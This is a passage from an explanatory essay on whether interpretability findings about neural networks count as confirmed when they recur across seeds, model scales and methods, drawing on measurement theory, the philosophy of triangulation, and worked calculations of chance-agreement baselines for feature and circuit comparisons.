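# Agreement across seeds, model scales and methods as a test of interpretability findings

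## What does it mean for an interpretability finding to recur?

Interpretability studies which properties of an input a neural network represents and the steps by which it turns that input into an output. Its findings are claims about particular networks, for example that a language model has an internal marker for French text, or that a few dozen of its components together carry out a grammatical task. Training produces these structures without anyone designing them, so researchers have no design to check a claim against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as taking a network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. One possible test is to repeat the analysis, retrain the network or use a different method, and see whether the result is the same. Researchers have not agreed on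 whether a finding must recur in this way to count.

### One sentence, taken apart

Even a simple finding, such as a model's accuracy on a task, can recur only if studies measure the same thing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later analysis of the same task in the same model, gives an accuracy of 79.7%. The figures probably differ because the papers used different scoring rules. A model can rate "Mary" above "John" and still rate some third word above both.

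A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. The numbers it computes on a given input are its activations. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from input to input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the list at each token's position is called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output back. Components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

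Researchers test whether a head matters for "Mary" by interfering with it. Ablation removes the head's contribution. The crudest version sets the head's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's usual output, which is nothing like zero. They instead substituted the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as three passes through the model: one on the original prompt, one on an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information, and one in which a single component's activation is copied from one run into the other. The component was necessary if an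 activation from the altered prompt destroys the preference for "Mary", and sufficient if an activation from the original prompt restores that preference in the altered run.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way to find a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Its simple algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and signal that this name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Name mover heads at the end of the sentence then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

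Wang and colleagues judged this circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They called a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, though the word more broadly refers to how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it leaves out everything irrelevant. The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding tests. Unexpectedly, some "backup" heads copy the name only after an experimenter has knocked out the regular name movers, so the structure an analysis finds depends partly on which components have already been knocked out.

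The circuit describes components of the model, whereas a feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this name has appeared before". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This makes single neurons poor places to look for features, so researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

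A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without naming them in advance. It is a small second network that encodes an activation $h$ as a long list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training penalises activity in $z$. Researchers inspect the texts that switch on each unit of $z$, known as a latent, and offer the latents as the model's features. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning. A latent for "repeated name" would be a welcome by-product of accurate and sparse rebuilding.

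To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and then trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations. Attribution gives each input word or internal component a score for its contribution to the output, so "Mary" and the second "John" might score high and "store" low.

These tools support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. Ablation and patching test whether the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Finding the same correlation in every repetition does not make it evidence of causation.

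### Where the question came from

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same internal features. They trained four, which all reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. When they paired units whose activations correlated, some units had near-perfect counterparts in the other networks and others had none. Groups of units in different networks often covered the same small subspace but divided it up differently. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They presented it as one of three deliberately speculative claims and called their own evidence anecdotal. That evidence was mainly that they had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse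 and fine texture, in several vision models. They also questioned the earlier work's reliance on correlation, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features.

### The same in what respect?

That doubt applies to any comparison of two networks. Wang and colleagues' name movers include head 9 of layer 9, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a name mover in that position if GPT-2 small is retrained. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, stand in the same relation to other components, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott treats shared function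 as the minimum and the rest as useful extra information. Components can correspond in some of these ways and not others. In Trott's study of heads that attend to the preceding token, such heads formed at similar times across retrained models, but their locations were much less consistent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser distinction, between weak and strong universality. Models show weak universality if they converge on the same algorithms, possibly with different internal encodings, and strong universality if the representations themselves converge. A report that a finding "replicated" is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind was found.

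### Four ways to repeat a finding

What the researcher changes between attempts matters just as much. The method seed is the randomness inside the interpretability method, such as an autoencoder's starting weights or the sample of prompts, with the studied model held fixed. The model seed is the random number that determines the model's own initial weights, and often the order of its training data, so changing it means retraining the model.

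| What changes | What stays fixed | Error that a disagreement could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Method seed or settings | The model and the method | A result that hangs on chance, or on an arbitrary choice in the analysis |
| Model seed | Architecture, training data and method | An accident of one training run, taken for a general fact |
| Scale or model family | The behaviour under study and the method | A result peculiar to one size, architecture or body of training data |
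| Method | The model and the behaviour | A bias in one method, which every rerun would reproduce |

Rerunning the method is the easiest of these. For the Mary and John circuit, this could mean sampling new sentences or changing the threshold for keeping a connection. A mismatch is a reason for caution, but both results may still be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly from the same models and obtained different sets of connections that did the same job.

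Retraining produces a different network to study. Suppose someone trained GPT-2 small's architecture again on the same text and the new network found "Mary" by a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues' account of the original network would still hold, but the broader claim that networks of this kind solve the task this way would fail. Trott borrows two terms from psychology to make this distinction. Idiographic research describes an individual case, and nomothetic research seeks general laws. Much interpretability work examines one model in the hope of finding a general law. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Retraining is also the test that outsiders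 can perform least often, because few developers release several seeds of one model. Trott used Pythia, a family of open models with nine seeds available at each of the four sizes he studied.

Testing a finding on a model of another scale or family changes many things at once. For example, two generations of a commercial model differ in size, architecture and training data, and usually in the autoencoders available for them. If the finding does not recur, it may be impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

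Changing the method while keeping the model fixed tests whether a finding depends on the method. Attribution research needs this test because, as Barez and colleagues note, different techniques can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The line between a new method and a new setting is blurred. Replacing zero ablation with average ablation changes one line of code, but it removes a specific source of distortion that no number of new prompts would have revealed. Whether two analyses could go wrong for the same reason matters more than whether they are called different methods.

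### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, distinguishes reliability from validity. If a person who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale ten times and it reads 72 each time, the scale is reliable, because repeating the measurement gives the same result. It isn't valid, because it doesn't measure what it claims to measure, the person's true weight. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies the theory to language models used as judges, separates random from systematic error. Random error scatters the readings, while systematic error shifts them all together, so weighing oneself again will not reveal it.

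A second bathroom scale of a different make might reveal an error in the first. Agreement between different measures of the same thing is called convergent validity, and it is one of several kinds of support for a measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) pairs it with discriminant evidence, the requirement that a measure should not correlate with things it isn't meant to capture. A scale that tracked height would agree fairly well with a good scale, since tall people tend to weigh more. Similarly, a fur detector would often agree with a dog detector, since most dogs have fur.

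In interpretability, rerunning a method with a new seed tests its reliability, and applying a second method tests convergent validity. Retraining doesn't fit either category well. It produces a new model, so it is more like weighing a second person: a different reading shows that people differ, but it isn't evidence that the first reading was wrong.

### Three proposals

One proposal is to reject any finding that fails to recur, but whether this is a good rule depends on what changes between repetitions. Measurement theory gives the proposal some support. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on measuring social concepts from text, lists stability as a prerequisite and puts agreement with an independent measure after it. An instrument that gives a different answer each time can hardly be measuring anything. But requiring a finding to recur across model seeds would reject a correct description of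 GPT-2 small because some other network works differently. Comparing lists of connections would also reject circuits that do the same job but whose listed connections differ.

Another proposal is that recurrence is sufficient for a finding to be true. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested a version of this in Gemma 2, a Google language model. They looked for SAE latents that become active when a prompt asks for a translation, in four settings that varied the languages of the source text, the translation and the instruction. Twenty-two latents turned up in all four. The researchers then doubled each latent's activation, or set it to zero, and scored the resulting translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Doubling one latent raised the score by 2.33 to 5.22 points, and zeroing it lowered the score in every setting, though by just 0.49 in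 one. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects. In Gemma 3 the search again found 22 recurring latents, and the researchers again singled out one. The contrast was less sharp there, since six of the others also shifted the score in the expected directions in all four settings, but more weakly. Even so, most of the recurring latents had little to do with how well the model translated, so finding that a latent repeatedly activates on translation prompts does not establish that it affects the translation.

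The remaining proposal treats recurrence as evidence that can be strong or weak and that other evidence can outweigh. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how circuit findings hold up under different reasonable choices of analysis, takes a related view of interpretability results in general, calling their evidentiary weight "a measurable property rather than an assumed one". On this view, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the Mary and John circuit replicated would be of limited use. Readers would want to know what the second analysis changed, which errors it could have shared with the first, and how much the two would have agreed if there had been no circuit to find.

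## Why would agreement be evidence that a finding is true?

Scientists relied on agreement between methods long before interpretability research existed. In the standard example, from the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued that molecules were real on the grounds that very different experiments gave roughly the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Philosophers of science call this strategy triangulation or robustness analysis. They disagree about why it works, and some doubt that it works often.

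### The argument

The argument for triangulation has four premises:

1. Each method is fallible but informative. It is more likely to give a positive result if the finding is true than if it is false.
2. The methods have different sources of error, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely.
3. If the finding is false, two positive results therefore require two unrelated mistakes. If it is true, they require none.
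4. Both methods give a positive result.

It follows that the finding is more probable than it was after a single positive result. Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. Some philosophers skip it and argue that agreement would be a miracle if the result were false. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reject this argument because a mistaken assumption shared by both methods would also explain the agreement. They defend triangulation as a way to control for the likely errors of each method. On their account, the phenomenon is a common cause of both sets of data, and each method adds its own errors. If those errors are unrelated, only the phenomenon connects the two sets of data.

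Whether two methods' errors are unrelated depends on the claim being tested. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two kinds of brain imaging: fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and MEG, which tracks the currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but not as evidence about which mental function it performs, because researchers interpret both with the same hypotheses about where functions are located. Similarly, two interpretability methods could provide independent evidence about whether an attention head matters for a task, but rely on the same assumption about what its output means.

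In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for shared error. As Thompson (2026) recounts in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, they started from the idea that a test score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. Suppose researchers measure people's courage and friendliness through self-ratings and ratings by friends. Convergent validity requires the two measures of courage to correlate strongly. Discriminant validity requires them to correlate more strongly than self-rated courage does with self-rated friendliness. If they don't, the self-ratings may mostly reflect an effect of rating oneself, such as a wish to make a good impression. Campbell and Fiske called the variation that comes from using the same procedure shared method variance, and they didn't expect it to be zero.

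A similar comparison is possible inside a network. Suppose that probes for two unrelated properties score high and low in the same layers, while a probe and a patching experiment for the same property show different patterns. The match between the probes would then probably come from the probing method itself. This comparison requires a second method. Campbell wrote in an unsent letter that "something knowable in only one manner has untestable validity".

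In a 1981 volume honouring Campbell, the philosopher William Wimsatt turned the idea into a general procedure. Researchers apply several independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, work out the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it doesn't. Wimsatt thought the procedure was mainly useful against systematic errors, since random ones would largely cancel out anyway. He considered it a rule of thumb that could fail, and warned of "illusions of robustness", which arise when researchers wrongly believe that their methods are independent.

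### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of agreement depends on independence. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims of the form "this attention head detects repeated names", of which 20% are true. Their method gives a positive result for 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. That makes 160 true positives and 240 false positives, so a claim that passes has a 40% chance of being true.

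Now they apply a second method with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first method's, 128 true claims and 72 false ones pass both tests, so a claim that passes both has a 64% chance of being true.

The same calculation works with odds. The odds after the tests are the odds before them multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are if the claim $H$ is true than if it is false. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$. For two positive results $E_1$ and $E_2$ with independent errors it is

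$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.64}{0.09} \approx 7.1.$$

Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that this multiplication is legitimate only if the results are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false.

Suppose instead that the methods share a weakness. When a claim is false, there is a 0.2 probability that some artefact, a product of the analysis with no counterpart in the network, fools both of them. Each method still has a false positive rate of 30% overall, so in the remaining cases it must go wrong by itself with probability 0.125, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$. Anyone who tested the methods separately would notice no difference from before. But the probability that both give a positive result for a false claim is now

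$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^2 = 0.2125$$

instead of 0.09. The likelihood ratio falls to $0.64/0.2125 \approx 3.0$, and the claim has a 43% chance of being true. The second method has added three percentage points to the 40% that the first one gave.

More methods with the same weakness don't help. For $n$ methods that all give a positive result, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n}.$$

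The top of the ratio is at most 1 and the bottom is at least 0.2, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/0.2 = 5$, however many methods agree and however well they detect true claims. If a claim started at 20%, agreement can therefore never raise its probability above 56%.

| Methods, all with positive results | Probability of truth, independent errors | Probability of truth, shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
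| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 43% |
| 3 | 83% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 29% |

The figures in the last column fall because imperfect methods should sometimes miss a true finding. Five methods that each detect 80% of true findings will all detect a given one only about a third of the time, whereas the artefact produces a positive result in all five whenever it is present. Perfect agreement among mediocre methods can therefore suggest an artefact. Researchers would do better to find a second method that is less likely to share the artefact. If the probability of a shared artefact were 0.1 instead of 0.2, with the same overall error rates, two positive results would make the claim 53% likely.

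Reruns of one method with new seeds share all of that method's biases. The philosopher Robert Hudson objected that accounts based on independence would allow triangulation with a single method, which he thought absurd. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that a single method can be enough, provided it has no bias. Repeated random sampling, for example, is the best way to estimate an average.

### Bottlenecks and surprising combinations

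Shared artefacts have misled scientists before. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and used several techniques to preserve the cells. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon describe the shared preparation as an inferential bottleneck, a step on which all the apparently separate lines of evidence depend.

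A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on a single bottleneck. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. For instance, they analysed the substance's chemical composition and molecular weight, and showed that an enzyme that breaks down DNA made the substance inactive. Critics objected that all six analyses used material purified in the same way, which might have contained up to 5% undetected protein. Avery's conclusion turned out to be correct, but the critics were right about the bottleneck. Until someone ruled out the protein, the six results together were much weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been.

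Two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when the methods that produced them have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both characteristics, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens because hair color and blood type are related among the suspects, even though the laboratory tests for them are unrelated. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common, but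 it shows that using different equipment and different theory doesn't guarantee the independence that the calculation requires.

### Objections to triangulation

Hudson also argued that triangulation is pointless in principle, because if one method is reliable, researchers don't need the others, and if none is reliable, adding more gains them nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this treats reliability as all or nothing. In the worked example, neither method is very reliable, yet together they raise the probability that the finding is true from 20% to 64% when their errors are independent.

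The independence of the methods is harder to defend. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) points out that researchers often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, which makes the two likely to agree. The same could happen if someone adjusted a new circuit-finding method until it recovered the known Mary and John circuit, then cited the match as confirmation. Stegenga also doubts that scientists can usually tell whether their methods are independent, or even in what respect they need to be.

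Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that independence comes in degrees and that researchers can investigate it by experiment. Neuroscientists came to trust fMRI without a full theory of the signal it measures, because direct electrical stimulation of a monkey's brain reliably produced corresponding images. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, which concerns agreement among theoretical models, argues that agreement can make a result somewhat more credible without full independence, but that high confidence requires researchers to show that every false assumption is independent. Critics and defenders tend to conflate these two claims. The distinction seems right, and it is a substantial concession to Stegenga, because few people would change their minds over a rise from 40% to 43%.

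Stegenga's next objection is that results from different methods may not be comparable. Cell cultures, mice and clinical experience produce different kinds of evidence, and translating between them requires further assumptions. Interpretability has the same problem, since a probe yields an accuracy and a circuit analysis yields a list of components. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think a full translation is unnecessary as long as the outputs of both methods change together when an experimenter changes the thing they are supposed to measure. This is easier to test in a neural network than in a brain, because anyone with access to the weights can alter an activation and rerun both analyses.

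Stegenga thinks the most serious objection is that methods usually disagree. His example is the spread of influenza. Clinicians tended to believe that it spread through close contact, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and staff seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, and cited mathematical models, animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to decide which masks to buy. The British guideline appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the evidence was weighed. In such cases, Stegenga writes, robustness is "worse than useless", because having several kinds of evidence caused the problem.

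*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015) responded with lessons from clinical research and argued that robustness has a critical role as an aim of inquiry. If it is an aim, then conflicting results show researchers what they still have to explain, which was also Wimsatt's fourth step. Thompson cites a case in which two indicators of how much the Earth is flattened at the poles gave different values. Geodesists kept both without forcing them to match, and the discrepancy led them to new data and useful hypotheses.

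These replies defend triangulation as a guide to research, but they don't settle what to believe in the meantime. Kuorikoski and Marchionni say researchers should weigh each method by what they know about its reliability, and suspend judgement if they know too little.

### Taking a vote

In *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) offer a way to reach an answer even when methods conflict. They take it from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who studied black households in Philadelphia in the 1890s. Du Bois had four ways to estimate a family's income, including the family's statement, the usual earnings in their occupations and the appearance of their home. He trusted none of them completely, so he based his figure on at least three.

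Heesen and colleagues model this as an election in which each method votes for an answer and ties are broken at random. Suppose three independent methods are choosing among four income brackets, and each has a 1/3 chance of picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. The vote is then right with probability 29/81, or about 36%, slightly better than any single method. They prove that this advantage holds for three or more methods of this kind, and that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of methods grows.

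They also consider a case that should favour the opponents of triangulation, in which one method is always right and the other two guess at random. The vote is right 9 times out of 16. Someone who knew which method was the good one would do better to use it alone, but someone who had to pick a method at random would be right only 8 times out of 16. If the good method is right only a third of the time, the advantage shrinks to 41/144 for the vote against 40/144 for a method picked at random.

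Taking a majority vote across methods helps researchers who don't know which method to trust, as is often the case in interpretability. The benefit can be tiny, though, and the proofs assume that the methods' errors are independent. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. If three of five methods share an artefact, they can outvote the two that are right.

### Agreement among models

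Unlike Perrin's experiments, deriving the same result from several theoretical models produces no new data. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that this kind of agreement is therefore irrelevant to how well a result is confirmed. For example, if several predator-prey models all assume infinite populations, the result they share may follow from that assumption.

Michael Weisberg has defended the practice. As Thompson describes this approach, modellers look for the common assumption that accounts for the shared result, and can then ask whether it holds in the real case. In *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness*, Lehtinen (2016) accepts Orzack and Sober's argument about direct evidence, but notes that real models usually have many other results. Observations that support those other results can indirectly support the shared one.

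Interpretability involves both kinds of agreement. Patching an activation in GPT-2 small is a measurement of an existing network, so Orzack and Sober's objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does apply if researchers derive the same behaviour from several simplified mathematical models of a network and treat that agreement as evidence about large language models.

### Ruling out rival explanations

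The philosopher Jonah Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, explains Schupbach's 2018 account using the example of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water. Robert Brown observed it in pollen grains in 1827. Einstein later explained it by the collisions of molecules, but rival explanations included currents in the water and a sexual drive inherent in pollen. Repeating the observation with another kind of pollen would not have excluded the sexual drive, but seeing the same motion in inorganic material did.

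On Schupbach's account, a new detection of a result supports a hypothesis if it meets the following conditions. Researchers have already detected the result by other means. The hypothesis explains those detections, but so does a competitor. The hypothesis strongly predicts that the new method will also detect the result, while the competitor strongly predicts that it won't. Finally, the new method does detect it. Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis $H$ explains some evidence $E$ by

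$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not-}E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not-}E)},$$

which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher the more $H$ makes $E$ to be expected. He proves that $H$ becomes more probable whenever the conditions hold.

This account suits many interpretability experiments better than a demand for complete independence. For example, switching from zero ablation to average ablation barely changes the method, but if an effect persists after the switch, it didn't come only from feeding later components an abnormal value. Kuorikoski and Marchionni consider ruling out errors in this way compatible with triangulation. Changing one thing at a time deals with suspected errors, while using a completely different method also offers some protection against errors nobody has thought of.

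Harris accepts that the account fits the experiments on Brownian motion but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions about the same system. Suppose two climate simulations treat clouds in incompatible ways, and in both, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 2 °C. The hypothesis that would explain this agreement is that the warming really exceeds 2 °C and that both simulations are adequate to show it, and not by luck. A scientist who believes that at most one treatment of clouds can be adequate must reject this hypothesis from the start. A scientist who believes the difference doesn't matter expects the simulations to agree anyway, so no rival explanation predicts that they will differ. The account also fails for a scientist who is unsure which of these views is right.

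Agreement might still be evidence when the sources can't all be reliable. Harris imagines a room in which exactly one person witnessed a murder, although the investigator doesn't know who. As more people independently name the same suspect, the investigator should become more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among them. Schupbach's account cannot explain why, since the investigator knows that they can't all be witnesses. Similarly, if one interpretability method assumes that every feature is a single direction in activation space and another assumes that features are something else, their agreement might be evidence for a finding even though at most one of those assumptions is true.

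### Applying the argument to opaque AI systems

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this literature to methods for explaining neural networks. Their main examples are attribution methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification, while LIME and SHAP score the contribution of each input feature. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers can't check the methods against it. Schuster and Boge propose two requirements instead.

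Explanatory robustness concerns agreement between methods. Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ be the explanations that two methods give for it. The methods must have the same explanatory goal, and there must be some transformation $\phi$ that puts the second explanation into a form comparable with the first. The requirement is that

$$d\big(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon,$$

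where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that depends on the context. In addition, if two cases $z_i$ and $z_j$ are sufficiently different, the first method's explanation of $z_i$ must differ from the second method's explanation of $z_j$. This is Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity again. Two methods that produced the same heatmap for every image would agree perfectly and explain nothing. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since different cases can occasionally have the same explanation.

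Under one proposal, researchers would first establish explanation method robustness, which applies to each method separately. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones. Earlier studies found failures of both requirements. Several kinds of saliency map looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights, and LIME and SHAP often disagreed with each other.

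Schuster and Boge treat both requirements as necessary for trustworthy explanations. This is plausible for single inputs, but for whole models its plausibility depends on what counts as similar. They suggest comparing models mainly by the probabilities the models assign to outputs. By that standard, two retrained copies of a network that give the same answers through different mechanisms are similar, and a method that correctly revealed the difference would fail the test. They allow that a comparison may sometimes need to include architecture, but this wouldn't distinguish the retrained copies, which have the same architecture.

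Their study is conceptual, with no new experiments. The failures they cite give reasons to distrust particular methods, but don't show whether methods that meet both requirements also tend to give correct explanations. The study leaves that question to benchmarks where researchers know the right answer in advance.

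## How is agreement measured, and how much arises by chance?

Schuster and Boge require two explanations to lie within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. This requirement means little without a measure of distance and a value for $\varepsilon$. The measure should ignore differences that don't affect what the networks compute, and the tolerance should take account of the null baseline, the score that would arise if there were nothing real to agree about.

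### Why unit-by-unit comparison fails

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons known as an MLP. In its simplest form the block computes

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x),$$

where $x$ comes from the residual stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Since $\sigma$ acts on every neuron in the same way,

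$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

The reordered block has different weights but computes the same function. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) confirmed this on a trained block, where a random reordering changed the output by at most 0.0000095, which is rounding error. Neuron 17 in one training run therefore has no particular reason to resemble neuron 17 in another. Reordering the attention heads within a layer also leaves the layer's function unchanged.

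The residual stream allows even more freedom. Many current transformers use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector of activations to a standard length before a component reads it. A rotation changes the individual numbers in the vector but not its length, so it doesn't interfere with the rescaling. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating everything that components write to the residual stream, and adjusting everything that reads from it to match, leaves the network's function exactly the same. This wouldn't work on the neurons inside an MLP, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

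*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two separately trained transformers by looking for one rotation of the residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in each layer, and a looser kind of reordering for the heads. Retrained networks may also differ in ways that no relabelling can undo. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, but the match holds only for activations, because different weights can produce the same activations.

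### Matching features

Two SAEs trained on the same model describe the same activation space, so rotation isn't a problem, but the order of their latents is still arbitrary. Each latent has a direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activation. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If the SAEs have directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$, one-to-one matching looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

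$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying all of them. Mean maximum cosine is simpler, because each latent just takes its best partner:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

Under mean maximum cosine, several latents can share a partner. If one SAE has three near-copies of a "French text" latent and the other has only one, all three copies score highly, whereas one-to-one matching would leave two of them with poor partners. Mean maximum cosine is therefore always at least as high as the one-to-one score. Neither measure works directly on SAEs from separately trained models, because their directions belong to different spaces. Researchers must either find a rotation between the spaces first or correlate the latents' activations on the same texts, much as Li and colleagues did with units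 in 2015.

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which makes the standard deviation 0.036. But taking the best of $m$ candidates raises the expected score, to at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

for an SAE with 16,384 latents. Even the best match among all 268 million possible pairs should reach only about 0.22. A threshold of 0.7 for counting two latents as the same feature is thus far above what random directions would produce.

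This baseline assumes that the random directions are isotropic, meaning spread evenly over the whole space. The activations of real models vary much more in some directions than in others, and latents may concentrate in those few directions. If random directions were confined to 25 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 would have an average cosine of about 0.7. A high cosine therefore rules out a chance match between isotropic directions, but two SAEs could also reach it because their latents concentrate in the same part of the space.

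### Counting shared connections

For circuits in the same model, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges (connections between components) that two circuits $A$ and $B$ share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 100 edges score only 0.33 on this measure, because the 100 shared edges are divided by the 300 distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

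Suppose two analyses each pick $k$ edges at random from a model with $E$. Each edge in one circuit has a $k/E$ chance of being in the other, so they share about $k^2/E$ edges, and the overlap is about

$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}.$$

A common way of representing GPT-2 small as a graph has 32,491 edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges would share little more than one edge on average, which gives a baseline overlap of 0.003. The baseline is much higher for heads because the model has only 144 of them. Two random sets of 26 heads, the size of the Mary and John circuit, would have an overlap of about 0.10.

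But circuit-finding methods don't pick edges at random. If a method tended to choose from the same 1,000 influential edges whatever the task, two 200-edge circuits that shared nothing specific to the task would still overlap by 0.11, which is 36 times the simple baseline. A better baseline would be the overlap between circuits that the same method finds for unrelated tasks.

### Comparing whole representations

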